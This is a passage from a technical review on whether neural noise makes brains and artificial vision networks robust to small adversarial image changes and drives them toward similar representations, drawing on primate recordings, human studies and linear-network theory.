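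Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to natural images, so the boundaries further away can vary. Noise probably has a similar limit. The largest guaranteed radius in the randomized smoothing results was 3, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Strong noise moves an image a long way overall, but only a short way towards any particular other image, so training with noise rarely produces images halfway between a lion and a race car. A noise-trained network might still do better than the adversarially trained ones, but showing this would require running the same test on it.

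### Shape and texture

People mostly recognize objects by their shape, while standard networks often rely on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. A network's shape bias is the percentage of times it chooses the shape, counting only the times it chooses either the shape or the texture.

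Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet50s on altered ImageNet photographs to see what would change this preference for texture. They applied each alteration to half the training images. The last row of the table combines noise, blur and colour distortion with milder cropping, more frequent alterations and longer training.

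| Change to the training images | Chose shape | Chose texture | Shape bias | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Blur | 14.1% | 41.7% | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 75.6% |
| Combination | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Noise increased shape bias more than any other single change, but the network still chose texture more than twice as often as shape. Texture choices fell by 9.6 points while shape choices rose by only 5.5, so some of the lost texture choices were replaced by answers that matched neither. This fits the idea that noise removes some features without necessarily replacing them with the ones people use. The noise was added to the pixels, so the result may not hold for noise inside a network.

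*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the original finding and measures a network's reliance on features by suppressing them in a controlled way. A test that sets shape against texture shows which has more influence on the network's answer, but the other may still matter a great deal in ordinary photographs. Shape bias is also a poor measure of what a network ignores. Feather and colleagues found that training on images with misleading textures, which reduces texture bias, didn't make metamers any easier to recognise.

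Training networks to remove noise may be more promising. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos that text-to-image generators, when used as classifiers, have a human-like shape bias and make errors similar to people's. Many such generators are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from images. But they also learn from captions and have to model whole images, so noise may not explain their similarity to people.

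### Unfamiliar corruptions

People can recognise objects in fog, in blurred photographs and in line drawings without practising on each. If training with noise led a network to use the same features as people, it should also help the network handle many disturbances that weren't in its training data.

In early tests, VOneNet's noise helped with some corruptions and hurt with others, and training on noisy pictures, as Jang and colleagues did, helped mainly with similar noise. Hermann and colleagues tested their networks on human-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects. Adding colour distortion to the training raised accuracy from 22.4% to 28.1%, adding blur as well raised it to 29.0%, and then adding noise raised it only to 29.8%.

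A test of noise needs more than one kind of network, because the benefit of brain-like filters can depend on the network they are attached to. In the 2024 experiments by Piper and colleagues, which used no noise, the V1 front end gave a relative gain on corrupted images of 10.3% with a ResNet18 back end but only 2.8% with VGG16.

In the most recent of these tests, Preble and colleagues (2026) also found narrow benefits from noise shaped by natural corruptions. This is little evidence that the network had learned the features that let people cope with all of these corruptions.

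## Are brains robust because they are noisy?

The case for copying the brain's noise assumes that brains resist the small computed changes that fool artificial networks. This is hard to test because a white-box attack requires the strengths of all the connections, which nobody knows for a brain. Researchers instead build a model of the brain, attack the model, and show the altered pictures to animals or people. These experiments can show that a brain is sensitive to small changes, but if the pictures have no effect, the brain may be robust or the model may be poor.

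### Making human faces look like monkey faces

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered pictures of human faces to pass for monkey faces, and vice versa. They also turned patterns of noise into human faces. They recorded from face-selective neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway that represents objects, while two monkeys just looked at a spot on the screen. The behavioural data came from people recruited online, who sorted the same pictures into two categories.

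The researchers tried up to eight ways of altering the pictures. The simplest blended a human face with the most similar monkey face. Another attacked 14 image networks at once. A third used a network fitted to the responses of 22 neurons in one monkey and changed the face until the predicted responses matched the average response to monkey faces.

Yuan and colleagues measured the size of each change as a mean squared error, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and tested sizes from 200 to 800. At 800, a typical pixel changes by 28 brightness levels, which is easy to see. At this size, the neuron-based method made people call 64% of the human faces monkeys. Untargeted damage, such as blur or random noise, made people call at most 14% of human faces monkeys, so poor image quality can't explain their mistakes. The researchers also trained a classifier on the responses of monkeys' neurons to unaltered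 faces. When applied to the neurons' responses to the altered faces, it labelled only 19% of them as monkeys.

Changing half of people's answers from human to monkey took a squared error of 750, compared with 2.1 for the networks. From monkey to human, it took 550, compared with 4.3. Yuan and colleagues describe the gap as more than 100 times, but add that this is probably an overestimate because attacks on networks are much easier to optimise. Squaring the error also makes the gap look larger. Measured by $L_2$ size, people withstood changes about 19 times as large as the networks did from human to monkey, and about 11 times as large from monkey to human. For comparison, adding the VOneBlock let ResNet50 withstand changes about four times as large.

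The pictures designed to fool the 14 networks had almost no effect on people or on the monkeys' neurons, even with the largest alterations. All eight networks tested for predicting the neurons' responses, including VOneNet, did poorly on altered pictures when fitted only to unaltered ones. But they did about as badly when fitted to one category of unaltered pictures and tested on another, so the problem isn't specific to attacks.

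### Sensitive neurons

The changes in these experiments were far larger than those in most tests of networks. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used $L_2$ budgets from 1 to 10. Turning a single pixel from black to white has an $L_2$ size of 1.73, which is more than the smallest of these budgets allows.

They recorded from 21 sites in monkey IT, each of which picked up several neurons. For site $i$, with average response $r_i(x)$ to picture $x$, they defined sensitivity as

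$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\left|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is how much the site's response varies across ordinary pictures. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst small change moves the response about as much as switching to a different picture typically does.

The researchers searched for the worst change using a model of the sites, starting with an adversarially trained ResNet50. They computed perturbations that should raise or lower each site's response, showed them to the monkey, and retrained the model on the results, repeating this over six days. At a perturbation budget of 1, the effect on the sites grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

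The sites were about 10 times less sensitive than units near the output of a standard ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The real difference from the adversarially trained networks is probably larger, because Guo and colleagues could attack the networks with full knowledge of their weights, whereas their model of the monkey was imperfect and still improving.

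Small changes could also override a site's category preferences. At a budget of 4.0, an altered picture from a site's least preferred category drove it, on average, as strongly as one from its most preferred category. At a budget of 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, went on to control several sites at once. In six experiments on three macaques, they recorded IT responses to ordinary pictures on one day, fitted a model overnight, and showed altered pictures the next day. They aimed to shift the activity of about 6 to 10 sites in a chosen direction, for instance by exciting one site and leaving the others unchanged.

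The typical shift in the chosen direction was 2.7 times the standard deviation of the responses to ordinary pictures, and about 2.6 times as large as the unwanted shift in other directions. Each picture needed its own perturbation, since the model predicted that a single fixed pattern would have almost no effect. Gaziv and colleagues set no limit on the size of the pixel changes. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by looking at the pictures rather than by testing what monkeys or people could see.

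These shifts are averages over about 40 presentations, so noise might still hide them on any one presentation. It probably doesn't at the most responsive of three example sites, where ordinary pictures evoked up to 294 spikes per second and the altered ones averaged 514. Those rates correspond to 29 and 51 spikes in the 100-millisecond window that the researchers used. A Poisson count with a mean of 29 has a standard deviation of 5.4, so the average response to the altered pictures is about four standard deviations above the site's strongest response to ordinary ones. If the gain also fluctuates with a variance of 0.1, it is still two standard deviations above.

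Guo and colleagues point out the paradox that individual sites in IT are surprisingly sensitive, yet perception seems robust. In a separate test, people who saw two pictures in quick succession detected a perturbation of size 1 only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Perception may only seem robust, and an attack aimed directly at it might succeed. Or the brain may correct the errors, either across the whole IT population or in the areas that receive its output. Gaziv and colleagues similarly suggest that many different patterns of IT activity may produce the same percept.

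Both studies used adversarially trained networks to design their perturbations. As Reznik and colleagues caution, this success doesn't show that monkeys and networks have the same boundaries between categories.

### Small changes that bias people

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether perturbations designed to fool networks also influence people. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its true class and the class the attack targeted. The perturbation changed each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 256. People made more errors with this perturbation than with the same perturbation flipped upside down. But a perturbation this large can also hide useful parts of the picture.

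The later experiments used changes of 2 to 16 levels, with unlimited viewing time. About 390 people in each experiment saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions came from the same photograph, so the original image gave no clue to the answer. In one experiment, the researchers altered one version towards cat and the other towards truck, and asked about each class in turn. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture.

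The perturbations biased people in the same direction as networks even at 2 levels, only twice the larger $L_\infty$ budget in the main VOneNet tests, but the effect on people was tiny. In the experiment with two target classes, people's choices matched the direction of a 2-level perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that hadn't been used to design the perturbations. When people had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

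Earlier evidence gave less support to the idea that people and networks share these sensitivities. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images, and this agreement fell close to chance when the researchers controlled for details such as which images and answers they offered. Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive test, in which people chose between two versions of one photograph. Such a choice can reveal a bias too weak to change what someone calls the photograph.

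People therefore aren't immune to adversarial perturbations, but their answers are far more stable than those of standard networks. Veerabadran and colleagues list four likely reasons, which don't include neural noise: people learn from richer experience, use vision for many tasks, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have visual systems with many feedback connections.

### How much noise is left after averaging?

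Noise can protect a brain only if some of it remains after neurons combine their signals. How much remains depends on the noise correlation, which *Neural population coding* defines as the correlation between two neurons' trial-by-trial variations when the stimulus stays the same. If $N$ neurons each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has noise correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

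$$\mathrm{Var}[\bar r]=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right].$$

Averaging the responses of 1,000 neurons with independent noise reduces the variance to 0.1% of one neuron's. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between neurons, the variance only falls to 10.1%, and adding more neurons can never bring it below 10%.

This strongly affects how well noise can hide a perturbation. Suppose a perturbation raises each neuron's average response by $0.1\sigma$, which is hard to notice in any one neuron. The best test on the 1,000 neurons can distinguish an altered picture from the original 94% of the time if the noise is independent, but only 56% of the time if the noise has a correlation of 0.1.

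But correlated noise hides a perturbation only if it pushes the neurons in the same pattern as the perturbation does. If the perturbation raises half of the responses and lowers the other half, a later neuron can subtract one half from the other. This cancels the shared noise, and the test is right 95% of the time.

The VOneBlock's noise is uncorrelated, so later layers could reduce it by averaging units that carry similar information. An average over all 1.6 million units would have less than a millionth of one unit's variance, but it would be useless for recognising objects because the units respond to different patterns in different places. VOneResNet50 has about 11 noisy responses for each colour value in the image. Even if those 11 were equivalent, averaging them would leave the noise about 30% as large as before. The network may therefore be robust partly because it has too few similar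 units to average the noise away.

A large population of cortical neurons may have many more similar units, in which case independent noise would improve its robustness much less. This affects both ways noise could help, because if later neurons can average the noise away, it neither masks a perturbation while an animal looks at a picture nor makes the animal's brain less likely to learn fragile features.

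### How precise is a population of neurons?

Single neurons are a poor guide to what a population can distinguish. In *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019) studied mice that needed less than 100 milliseconds to judge the orientation of visual patterns. When the patterns were barely visible, individual V1 neurons fired so rarely and unreliably that the orientation could not be determined from any one of them. Performance improved quickly as neurons were combined.

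Stringer and colleagues (2021) measured this in mice on a much larger scale, recording up to 50,000 neurons. According to *Neuron populations across layer 2-6 in the mouse visual cortex*, they found that the population could distinguish differences between stimuli almost 100 times smaller than the mice could in their behaviour. They concluded that other parts of the brain, rather than noise in the sensory neurons, mainly limit what mice perceive.

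If V1 is this precise, its noise leaves plenty of information about small changes to the image, and mice must be ignoring most of that information for some other reason. This is strong evidence that noise in V1 doesn't hide small changes, at least in mice and for simple differences between stimuli. It is weaker evidence about noise in later areas or about adversarial changes to photographs.

There must be a limit to this precision, however. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) identified a kind of correlation that no amount of averaging can remove. Let $f'$ be the list of how much each neuron's average response changes when the stimulus changes slightly. As *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* explains, the harmful correlations add a term $c\,f'f'^{\top}$ to the noise covariance, where $c$ is a positive constant. The noise then moves the neurons exactly as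 a small change in the stimulus would. If the information without this term is $I_0$, the information with it is

$$I=\frac{I_0}{1+c\,I_0},$$

which can never exceed $1/c$. Information here measures precision, and the smallest detectable change is proportional to $1/\sqrt I$.

Suppose that each neuron adds 0.001 to $I_0$, with orientation measured in degrees, and that $c=1$. Going from 1,000 neurons to a million would reduce the smallest detectable change from 1 degree to 0.03 without the correlations, but only from 1.4 degrees to 1.0 with them.

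Such correlations arise naturally when a large population gets its input from a smaller one. The noise in the input follows the same path as the signal, and the larger population can't contain more information than it receives, as *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out. *Modelling the neural code in large populations of correlated neurons* simulates 200 neurons that respond to a noisy version of an orientation. Each neuron's own noise is independent of the others', so larger groups carry more and more information about the noisy orientation. But their information about the true orientation can't exceed a limit set by the noise in the input.

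The harmful correlations are hard to measure because even very weak ones matter in a large population. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* shows how they could work in a pair of macaque neurons that prefer similar depths. When an object's depth changes slightly, both neurons respond more or both respond less, so shared noise looks like a change in depth. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) reported signs of such correlations in recordings from large populations.

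This doesn't necessarily contradict Stringer and colleagues. The limit may exist but be much finer than anything a mouse can use. For noise to explain robust behaviour, the limit would have to be coarse enough that the rest of the brain couldn't detect the perturbations.

Noise in the eye seems too weak to hide small perturbations by itself. If independent noise with standard deviation $\eta$ affects every colour value, it reaches V1 with correlations that averaging can't remove. Even so, an ideal observer who knows which perturbation to look for can detect one of $L_2$ size $\varepsilon$ with probability $\Phi(\varepsilon/2\eta)$. To keep this below 75% for Guo and colleagues' smallest perturbations, $\eta$ would have to be at least 0.74, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Noise that strong would make every photograph look like static. People probably miss these perturbations because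 they don't know what to look for, or because later stages of the brain discard the information.

### Other explanations for neural noise

The brain could be noisy for reasons unrelated to robustness. Preble and colleagues say it is debated whether the noise is beneficial or represents uncertainty.

The simplest alternative is that brains are noisy because reliable neurons would use too much energy. Under the Poisson rule, doubling a neuron's signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many spikes. A brain that can average over many unreliable, low-energy neurons may gain little from making each one more reliable. On this view, noise is a side effect of saving energy, and the brain would be better off without it if precision took no extra energy.

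Orbán and colleagues (2016) propose that the variability is part of how the brain computes. An ambiguous picture has several possible interpretations, some more probable than others. They suggest that a population's activity at each moment represents one interpretation, drawn at random according to its probability, so the spread of activity over time shows how uncertain the brain is. Echeveste and colleagues (2020) trained a model of a cortical circuit to produce such samples, and it developed rhythms and bursts of activity like those in cortex. Variability that represents uncertainty should be greater for a blurred picture than for a clear one. VOneNet's noise depends only on how strongly each unit responds, so it doesn't represent uncertainty in this way.

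Beck and colleagues (2012) argue that much of the variability in behaviour comes from approximations. Working out exactly what caused an image is too difficult, so the brain uses shortcuts that are often slightly wrong. The errors depend on details of the image, so they look random to an experimenter who ignores those details. This fits the finding that mice are much less precise than their V1 neurons. But if an error follows entirely from the image, it should recur each time the same image appears. Approximations therefore explain variable behaviour across different images better than they explain variable spike counts for the same image.

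These accounts make different predictions about what would happen if an experimenter could make an animal's visual neurons less noisy without changing their average responses. The last column of the table is an extrapolation, since the energy, sampling and approximation accounts weren't designed to explain adversarial perturbations.

| Account of the noise | Ordinary vision with less noise | Resistance to small targeted changes |
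|---|---|---|
| It makes vision robust | The same or slightly better | Worse |
| It saves energy | The same or better, at a higher energy cost | The same or better |
| It represents uncertainty | Overconfident when the picture is ambiguous | Unclear, but perhaps worse for ambiguous pictures |
| Approximations cause most errors | Little change | Little change |

A loss of resistance on unambiguous pictures would therefore be the best evidence that noise makes brains robust. But if the animal's brain had already used noise to learn robust features, removing the noise in adulthood might do little harm, as with VOneResNet50. A complete test would also have to reduce the noise while the animal was learning to see.

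None of the four studies of perturbed pictures in monkeys and people changed the amount of neural noise, so they can't separate these accounts. Attention might provide a partial test. *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations* found that attention reduces fluctuations in the gain that neurons in the visual area V4 share, so an experimenter could check whether small perturbations affect a monkey's choices more when it is attending to the picture. But attention also changes how strongly neurons respond, and the experimenter would need to separate that effect from the reduction in noise.

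## Can noise drive different learners to the same representation?

Two learners may represent photographs alike just because they saw the same ones. The strongest claim for noise is that it is a separate cause of similarity, so that brains and artificial networks resemble each other partly because both compute with noise. For this to be true, noise must favour one internal representation over others that would work equally well for the task.

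### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when noise drives different learners to the same representation in a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The network turns an input $x$ into hidden activity $h=W_1x$ and then into an output $W_2h$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices. The output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged but can rotate and stretch the hidden activity. Stretching changes the representational similarity matrix, though rotation doesn't.

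To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues gave a network 16 items, such as a pea, and had it output each item's place in a hierarchy of categories like "plant" and "animal". They found weights that did this perfectly while the 16-by-16 grid of hidden activity formed a picture of an elephant. The similarity matrix had plenty of structure, but none of it was related to the hierarchy.

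### Input noise and weight noise

They then worked out which of the perfect networks suffer least from noise. Independent noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$ on every input changes the output by $W_2W_1\xi$, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2+c,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries and $c$ doesn't depend on the noise. This is Bishop's penalty for a linear network, whose sensitivity is simply $W_2W_1$. The penalty favours a small overall function, but every way of dividing that function between the two layers costs the same. The elephant network resists input noise as well as any other.

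Noise in the weights has a different effect. If every weight in both layers gets independent noise, scaled to keep the formula simple, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2+c\right),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. The hidden activity $W_1X$ multiplies the noise in the second layer, and the readout weights $W_2$ multiply the noise in the first. Shrinking one means enlarging the other, so there is a best balance.

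Every network at that balance has the same similarity matrix. When no input is a combination of the others, the matrix is $(Y^\top Y)^{1/2}$, where the columns of $Y$ are the correct outputs. $Y^\top Y$ measures how alike those outputs are, so items that are close in the hierarchy get similar hidden activity. Good performance on new data doesn't guarantee that networks share a representation. Braun and colleagues showed that a network can do as well as possible on a second set of examples and still have almost any representation of the first.

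The smallest case has one weight per layer, with $w_1w_2=1$, so that the network copies its input. Input noise produces the same output error for every such pair of weights. Weight noise adds a mean squared error proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). With an input of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each weight, the output is typically off by 0.14 in the first network and 1.0 in the second. The second network's error is larger because its hidden activity of 10 multiplies any error in the readout weight.

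The same arithmetic works for other kinds of noise. The table shows the average squared error in the output for an input of 1, as a multiple of the noise variance, leaving out the small product of two noise terms. For noise proportional to the weights, the variance is that of the relative error in each weight. Only the first two rows correspond to cases that Braun and colleagues analysed.

| Where the noise acts | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
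|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| Each weight, with equal strength | 2 | 100.01 |
| Each weight, in proportion to the weight | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden activity, with fixed strength | 1 | 0.01 |
| Hidden activity, with variance equal to the activity | 1 | 0.1 |

The third row makes it hard to apply the theorem to brains. Synapses are the nearest biological counterpart to weights, but a synapse that fails to transmit loses its whole contribution, so a strong synapse produces more noise than a weak one. If the noise is proportional to the weight, strengthening a unit's inputs and weakening its outputs carries no penalty, and the noise no longer determines a single balance between them.

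### Noise in the units

Braun and colleagues didn't analyse noise in unit activity, the kind used in VOneNets. This noise favours the lopsided network in the bottom two rows of the table, because a network can reduce its effect by amplifying the signal before the noise is added.

A penalty on energy use would prevent that. Suppose a linear network has equally strong noise in every hidden unit and is also penalized for its squared activity. The noise adds a penalty on $\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ and the energy penalty adds one on $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2$, so the total has the same form as the penalty from weight noise and fixes the similarity matrix in the same way. In the one-weight example, with the two penalties equally strong, the pairs again have total penalties of 2 and 100.01. Brains might be under this pressure because their neurons are noisy and their spikes use energy, although the noise isn't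 equally strong in every cell.

VOneNet adds noise after fixed filters, so the noise acts as input noise for the layers that training can change. If those layers were linear, the noise would constrain only the function they compute together, not the representations between them. In a real, nonlinear back end, noise can also change which function the network learns, and the representations can change with it. This may be why training on noisy pictures brought VGG-19's later layers closer to the brain in Jang and colleagues' experiment. If so, the experiment doesn't show that noise selects one representation for a given function, because the network learned a different function.

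Braun and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, with two layers and 1,024 rectified hidden units, to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed the weights without changing any of the networks' answers on the training images. Weight noise did more damage after they strengthened units' incoming weights and weakened their outgoing ones, added units that contributed nothing to the output, or duplicated units. Duplication increased the damage less than the other changes did because some of the noise averages out across the copies. Input noise did more damage only after they altered the weights for input patterns that never occur in the training images.

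These results match the linear theory, but they only show which representations tolerate noise in networks that are already trained. Braun and colleagues didn't test whether networks trained with weight noise arrive at the same similarity matrix, so that question remains open.

### What a high predictivity score can hide

The regression behind a neural predictivity score can succeed even when the two systems compute different things. For example, a hidden layer that copies its input unchanged can perfectly predict the hidden layer of any linear network that receives the same input. The reverse often fails, since a layer that keeps only the sum of two inputs loses their difference.

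Braun and colleagues let the weights of small linear networks drift at random among equally good solutions, and at each step they predicted one network's hidden activity from another's. Prediction scores were slightly higher on average when the two networks computed the same function, but the kind of representation mattered more. Networks with flexible representations, which also carry information the task doesn't need, were the best predictors of networks that computed a different function. Among pairs that computed the same function, scores were lowest when a network that kept only the task-relevant information was used to predict a flexible one.

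The same caution applies to the V1 scores of VOneNet and other image networks. A layer that retains a lot of information about the image has an advantage, whether or not it uses that information as V1 does. A high V1 score is harder to achieve than a match in these small examples, because cortical neurons respond nonlinearly to pixels, so copying the image wouldn't be enough. Also predicting the network's activity from the neurons would help reveal a one-sided match, but 102 neurons are too few to reconstruct a large layer.

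Similarity matrices have a related weakness. When Braun and colleagues let flexible networks drift, the correlations between the networks' matrices rose and fell unpredictably, although each network kept computing the same function. A poor match between a network and a brain therefore doesn't prove that they compute different things. Comparing their matrices reveals something about function only if something else, such as weight noise, has already fixed both matrices.

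### The noise that ordinary training already has

Ordinary training is random even when the network isn't, because each update uses a small random batch of examples. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) argue in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that this randomness can be enough to make the representations of different linear networks agree perfectly. The title refers to a proposal that large models come to represent the world in similar ways even when their designs and data differ.

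The two networks can have different widths and depths, and different fixed layers before and after the part that learns. They can also receive the same examples in different forms, as long as an invertible linear transformation converts one form into the other. After training, the similarity between any two examples is the same in every layer of both networks, up to a constant factor.

Ziyin and Chuang approximate the effect of random batches as an extra penalty on the average squared gradient. In the one-weight example, if the output misses its target by $e$, the loss $e^2$ has squared gradients that add up to

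$$4e^2x^2\left(w_1^2+w_2^2\right).$$

This contains the same sum as the penalty for weight noise, so it also favours (1, 1) over (10, 0.1). The targets must themselves be noisy, because otherwise $e$ would reach zero and the penalty would vanish.

The proof applies to networks that have settled at the minimum of the loss with a vanishingly small learning rate. Ziyin and Chuang report that experiments with deep linear networks confirmed the result, and they list several conditions under which it fails. Without randomness in the updates, the final representation depends on the starting weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes it depend on the form of the input. Agreement also fails if each network's data contain features that the other's lack, or if the networks receive the labels in different forms. Real models score only about 0.2 on a standard similarity measure, where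 1 is perfect agreement.

*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which introduced the theorem, attributes the convergence to the irreversibility of training. If that is right, noise from random training batches can lead different learners to the same representation without any randomness in their responses. But a standard ResNet50 is also trained on random batches, so this kind of noise can't explain how VOneNet differs from it.

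Braun and colleagues' matrix for weight noise also depends on the correct outputs, so it stays the same under any invertible transformation of the inputs but changes with the task. An image network learns from 1,000 category labels, while a monkey has to find food, avoid danger and recognise other monkeys. Even if the same kind of noise acted on both, their representations would match only to the extent that their tasks overlap.

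### Information that survives noise

A broader argument for convergence starts from noise in the world. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis. As described in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, it holds that a short summary usually captures what matters about a system from far away, that human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones. In a set of slides, Wentworth limits this to most human concepts.

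*The Telephone Theorem* describes how noise limits the spread of information, which it compares to a party game where players whisper a message along a line. Its example is someone judging a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away, with many layers of air molecules in between. Each layer passes on some information and loses some. Over a long enough chain, only information that every step preserves perfectly gets through. If a signal keeps 99% of its correlation with the source at each step, it keeps 90% after 10 steps but only 0.004% after 1,000.

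*Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes the surviving information as what many places share. For example, a gear's rotation can be learned from any part of the gear. Once the rotation is known, the small vibrations of one piece of metal give no information about those of a distant piece. Observers who look at different parts of the gear can therefore learn the same rotation.

Neural noise fills a gap in this argument, because noise in the outside world can't explain why people don't use non-robust features. These features are information that has already reached the camera or the eye and helps to predict what the object is. Noise inside the learner might explain why people don't use them, by masking faint patterns after they arrive.

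But the theorem about long chains doesn't apply directly to visual systems or image networks, which have a limited number of stages. A signal can lose a little at each stage and still reach the end. Neural noise also filters patterns by strength, so strong but irrelevant ones, such as the grass behind a cow, can survive.

Redundancy doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones either. A faint texture that covers a whole image is as redundant as the rotation of a gear, because each patch helps predict the others. Like the 100 copies of feature B in the earlier example, the texture can survive independent noise and still be easy to reverse.

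The natural abstraction hypothesis is also mainly about which information learners keep, but the similarity matrix depends on how they arrange it. The elephant network kept everything it needed to place a pea in the hierarchy. So two learners could share all their concepts and still have very different similarity matrices.

Several readers questioned the hypothesis in the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One pointed out that languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. This reader accepted that short summaries are useful but doubted that there is a unique set of them. They also suggested that training to remove noise is one of several pressures that could shape a learner's abstractions. Another reader argued that when a summary is still too large for a learner to handle, what the learner discards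 depends on its values.

Wentworth replied that learners needn't use all the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may never need the concept of snow. He claims that the possible abstractions are distinct from one another, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow can't have slightly different ones. If so, noise could help a learner settle on one of these abstractions, but the learner's needs and surroundings would determine which ones it considers.

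*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical description of those abstractions as redundant information. Similar noise in brains and networks could support the hypothesis even if the mathematical description is wrong.

### Separating noise from data

Noise can only select among the features in the data, and if two learners have different data, it can make their representations less similar. Suppose one learner's images contain the strong feature A and the faint feature B from the earlier two-feature example. The other learner's images contain B and a different strong feature, C, with the same average and spread as A. Without noise, both learners get 80% of their average score from B. After training with noise of variance 0.25, they get less than 5% from B, and one relies almost entirely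 on A while the other relies almost entirely on C.

On a common set of images in which the three features vary independently within each class, the two learners' scores would correlate at 0.8 without noise and at almost zero with it. Noise makes each learner more robust but leaves the two with less in common. If both had trained on images containing A, noise would have made the features they use more alike.

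Umar and Laio (2026) come close to separating the effects of noise and data in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. They varied the amount of label noise and the number of training examples independently, then measured how well one network's hidden activity predicts which examples are close together in another's.

In their simplest case, two identical linear networks learn the same rule from separate sets of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. With $\alpha=n/d$ and a signal-to-noise ratio of $S$, the correlation between the two networks' learned hidden weights is

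$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S}{S+1/(\alpha-1)}, & \alpha>1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha S}{S+1/(1-\alpha)}, & \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

The next table gives some values from this formula.

| Examples per input value, $\alpha$ | Correlation when $S=1$ | Correlation when $S=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

More label noise makes the networks less alike at any amount of data. More data usually makes them more alike, except near $\alpha=1$, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every example, including the noise in its label. Umar and Laio found the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random. Networks with more closely aligned representations didn't always do better on new examples.

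Umar and Laio's result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that noise brings learners together, because their label noise differs from neural noise. They set the wrong labels once, separately for each network, and kept them throughout training, so each network could learn its own set of errors. Neural noise changes on every presentation, so a network can't memorise it, and over many presentations it acts as a penalty. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem also requires noisy labels, but it describes networks at the minimum of the average loss on shared examples, where separate errors in small samples don't arise.

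A more direct experiment would train many pairs of image networks while varying their noise and their photographs independently. Some pairs would have no noise, and others would have fresh noise in the pixels, the units or the weights, drawn separately for each network. Within each group, some pairs would train on the same photographs, some on different photographs of the same objects, and some on photographs of the objects against different kinds of background. All networks would have the same labels and weight decay. The researchers would then compare the networks' similarity matrices on clean photographs that none of them had trained on.

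If noise drives convergence by itself, it should make the networks more alike even when their photographs differ, and weight noise should have a larger effect than pixel noise. If the data are responsible, the resemblance should depend on the photographs and hardly change with the noise. The two-feature calculation predicts that noise makes networks more alike when their photographs share strong features and less alike when the photographs share only faint ones.

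The researchers would also need to compare pairs of networks with similar accuracy, because noise strong enough to ruin recognition could make networks alike by leaving them with little information. They should compare each network with brain recordings from monkeys or people as well, because networks could converge on a representation that no brain uses, and robust networks can still classify images differently from people.
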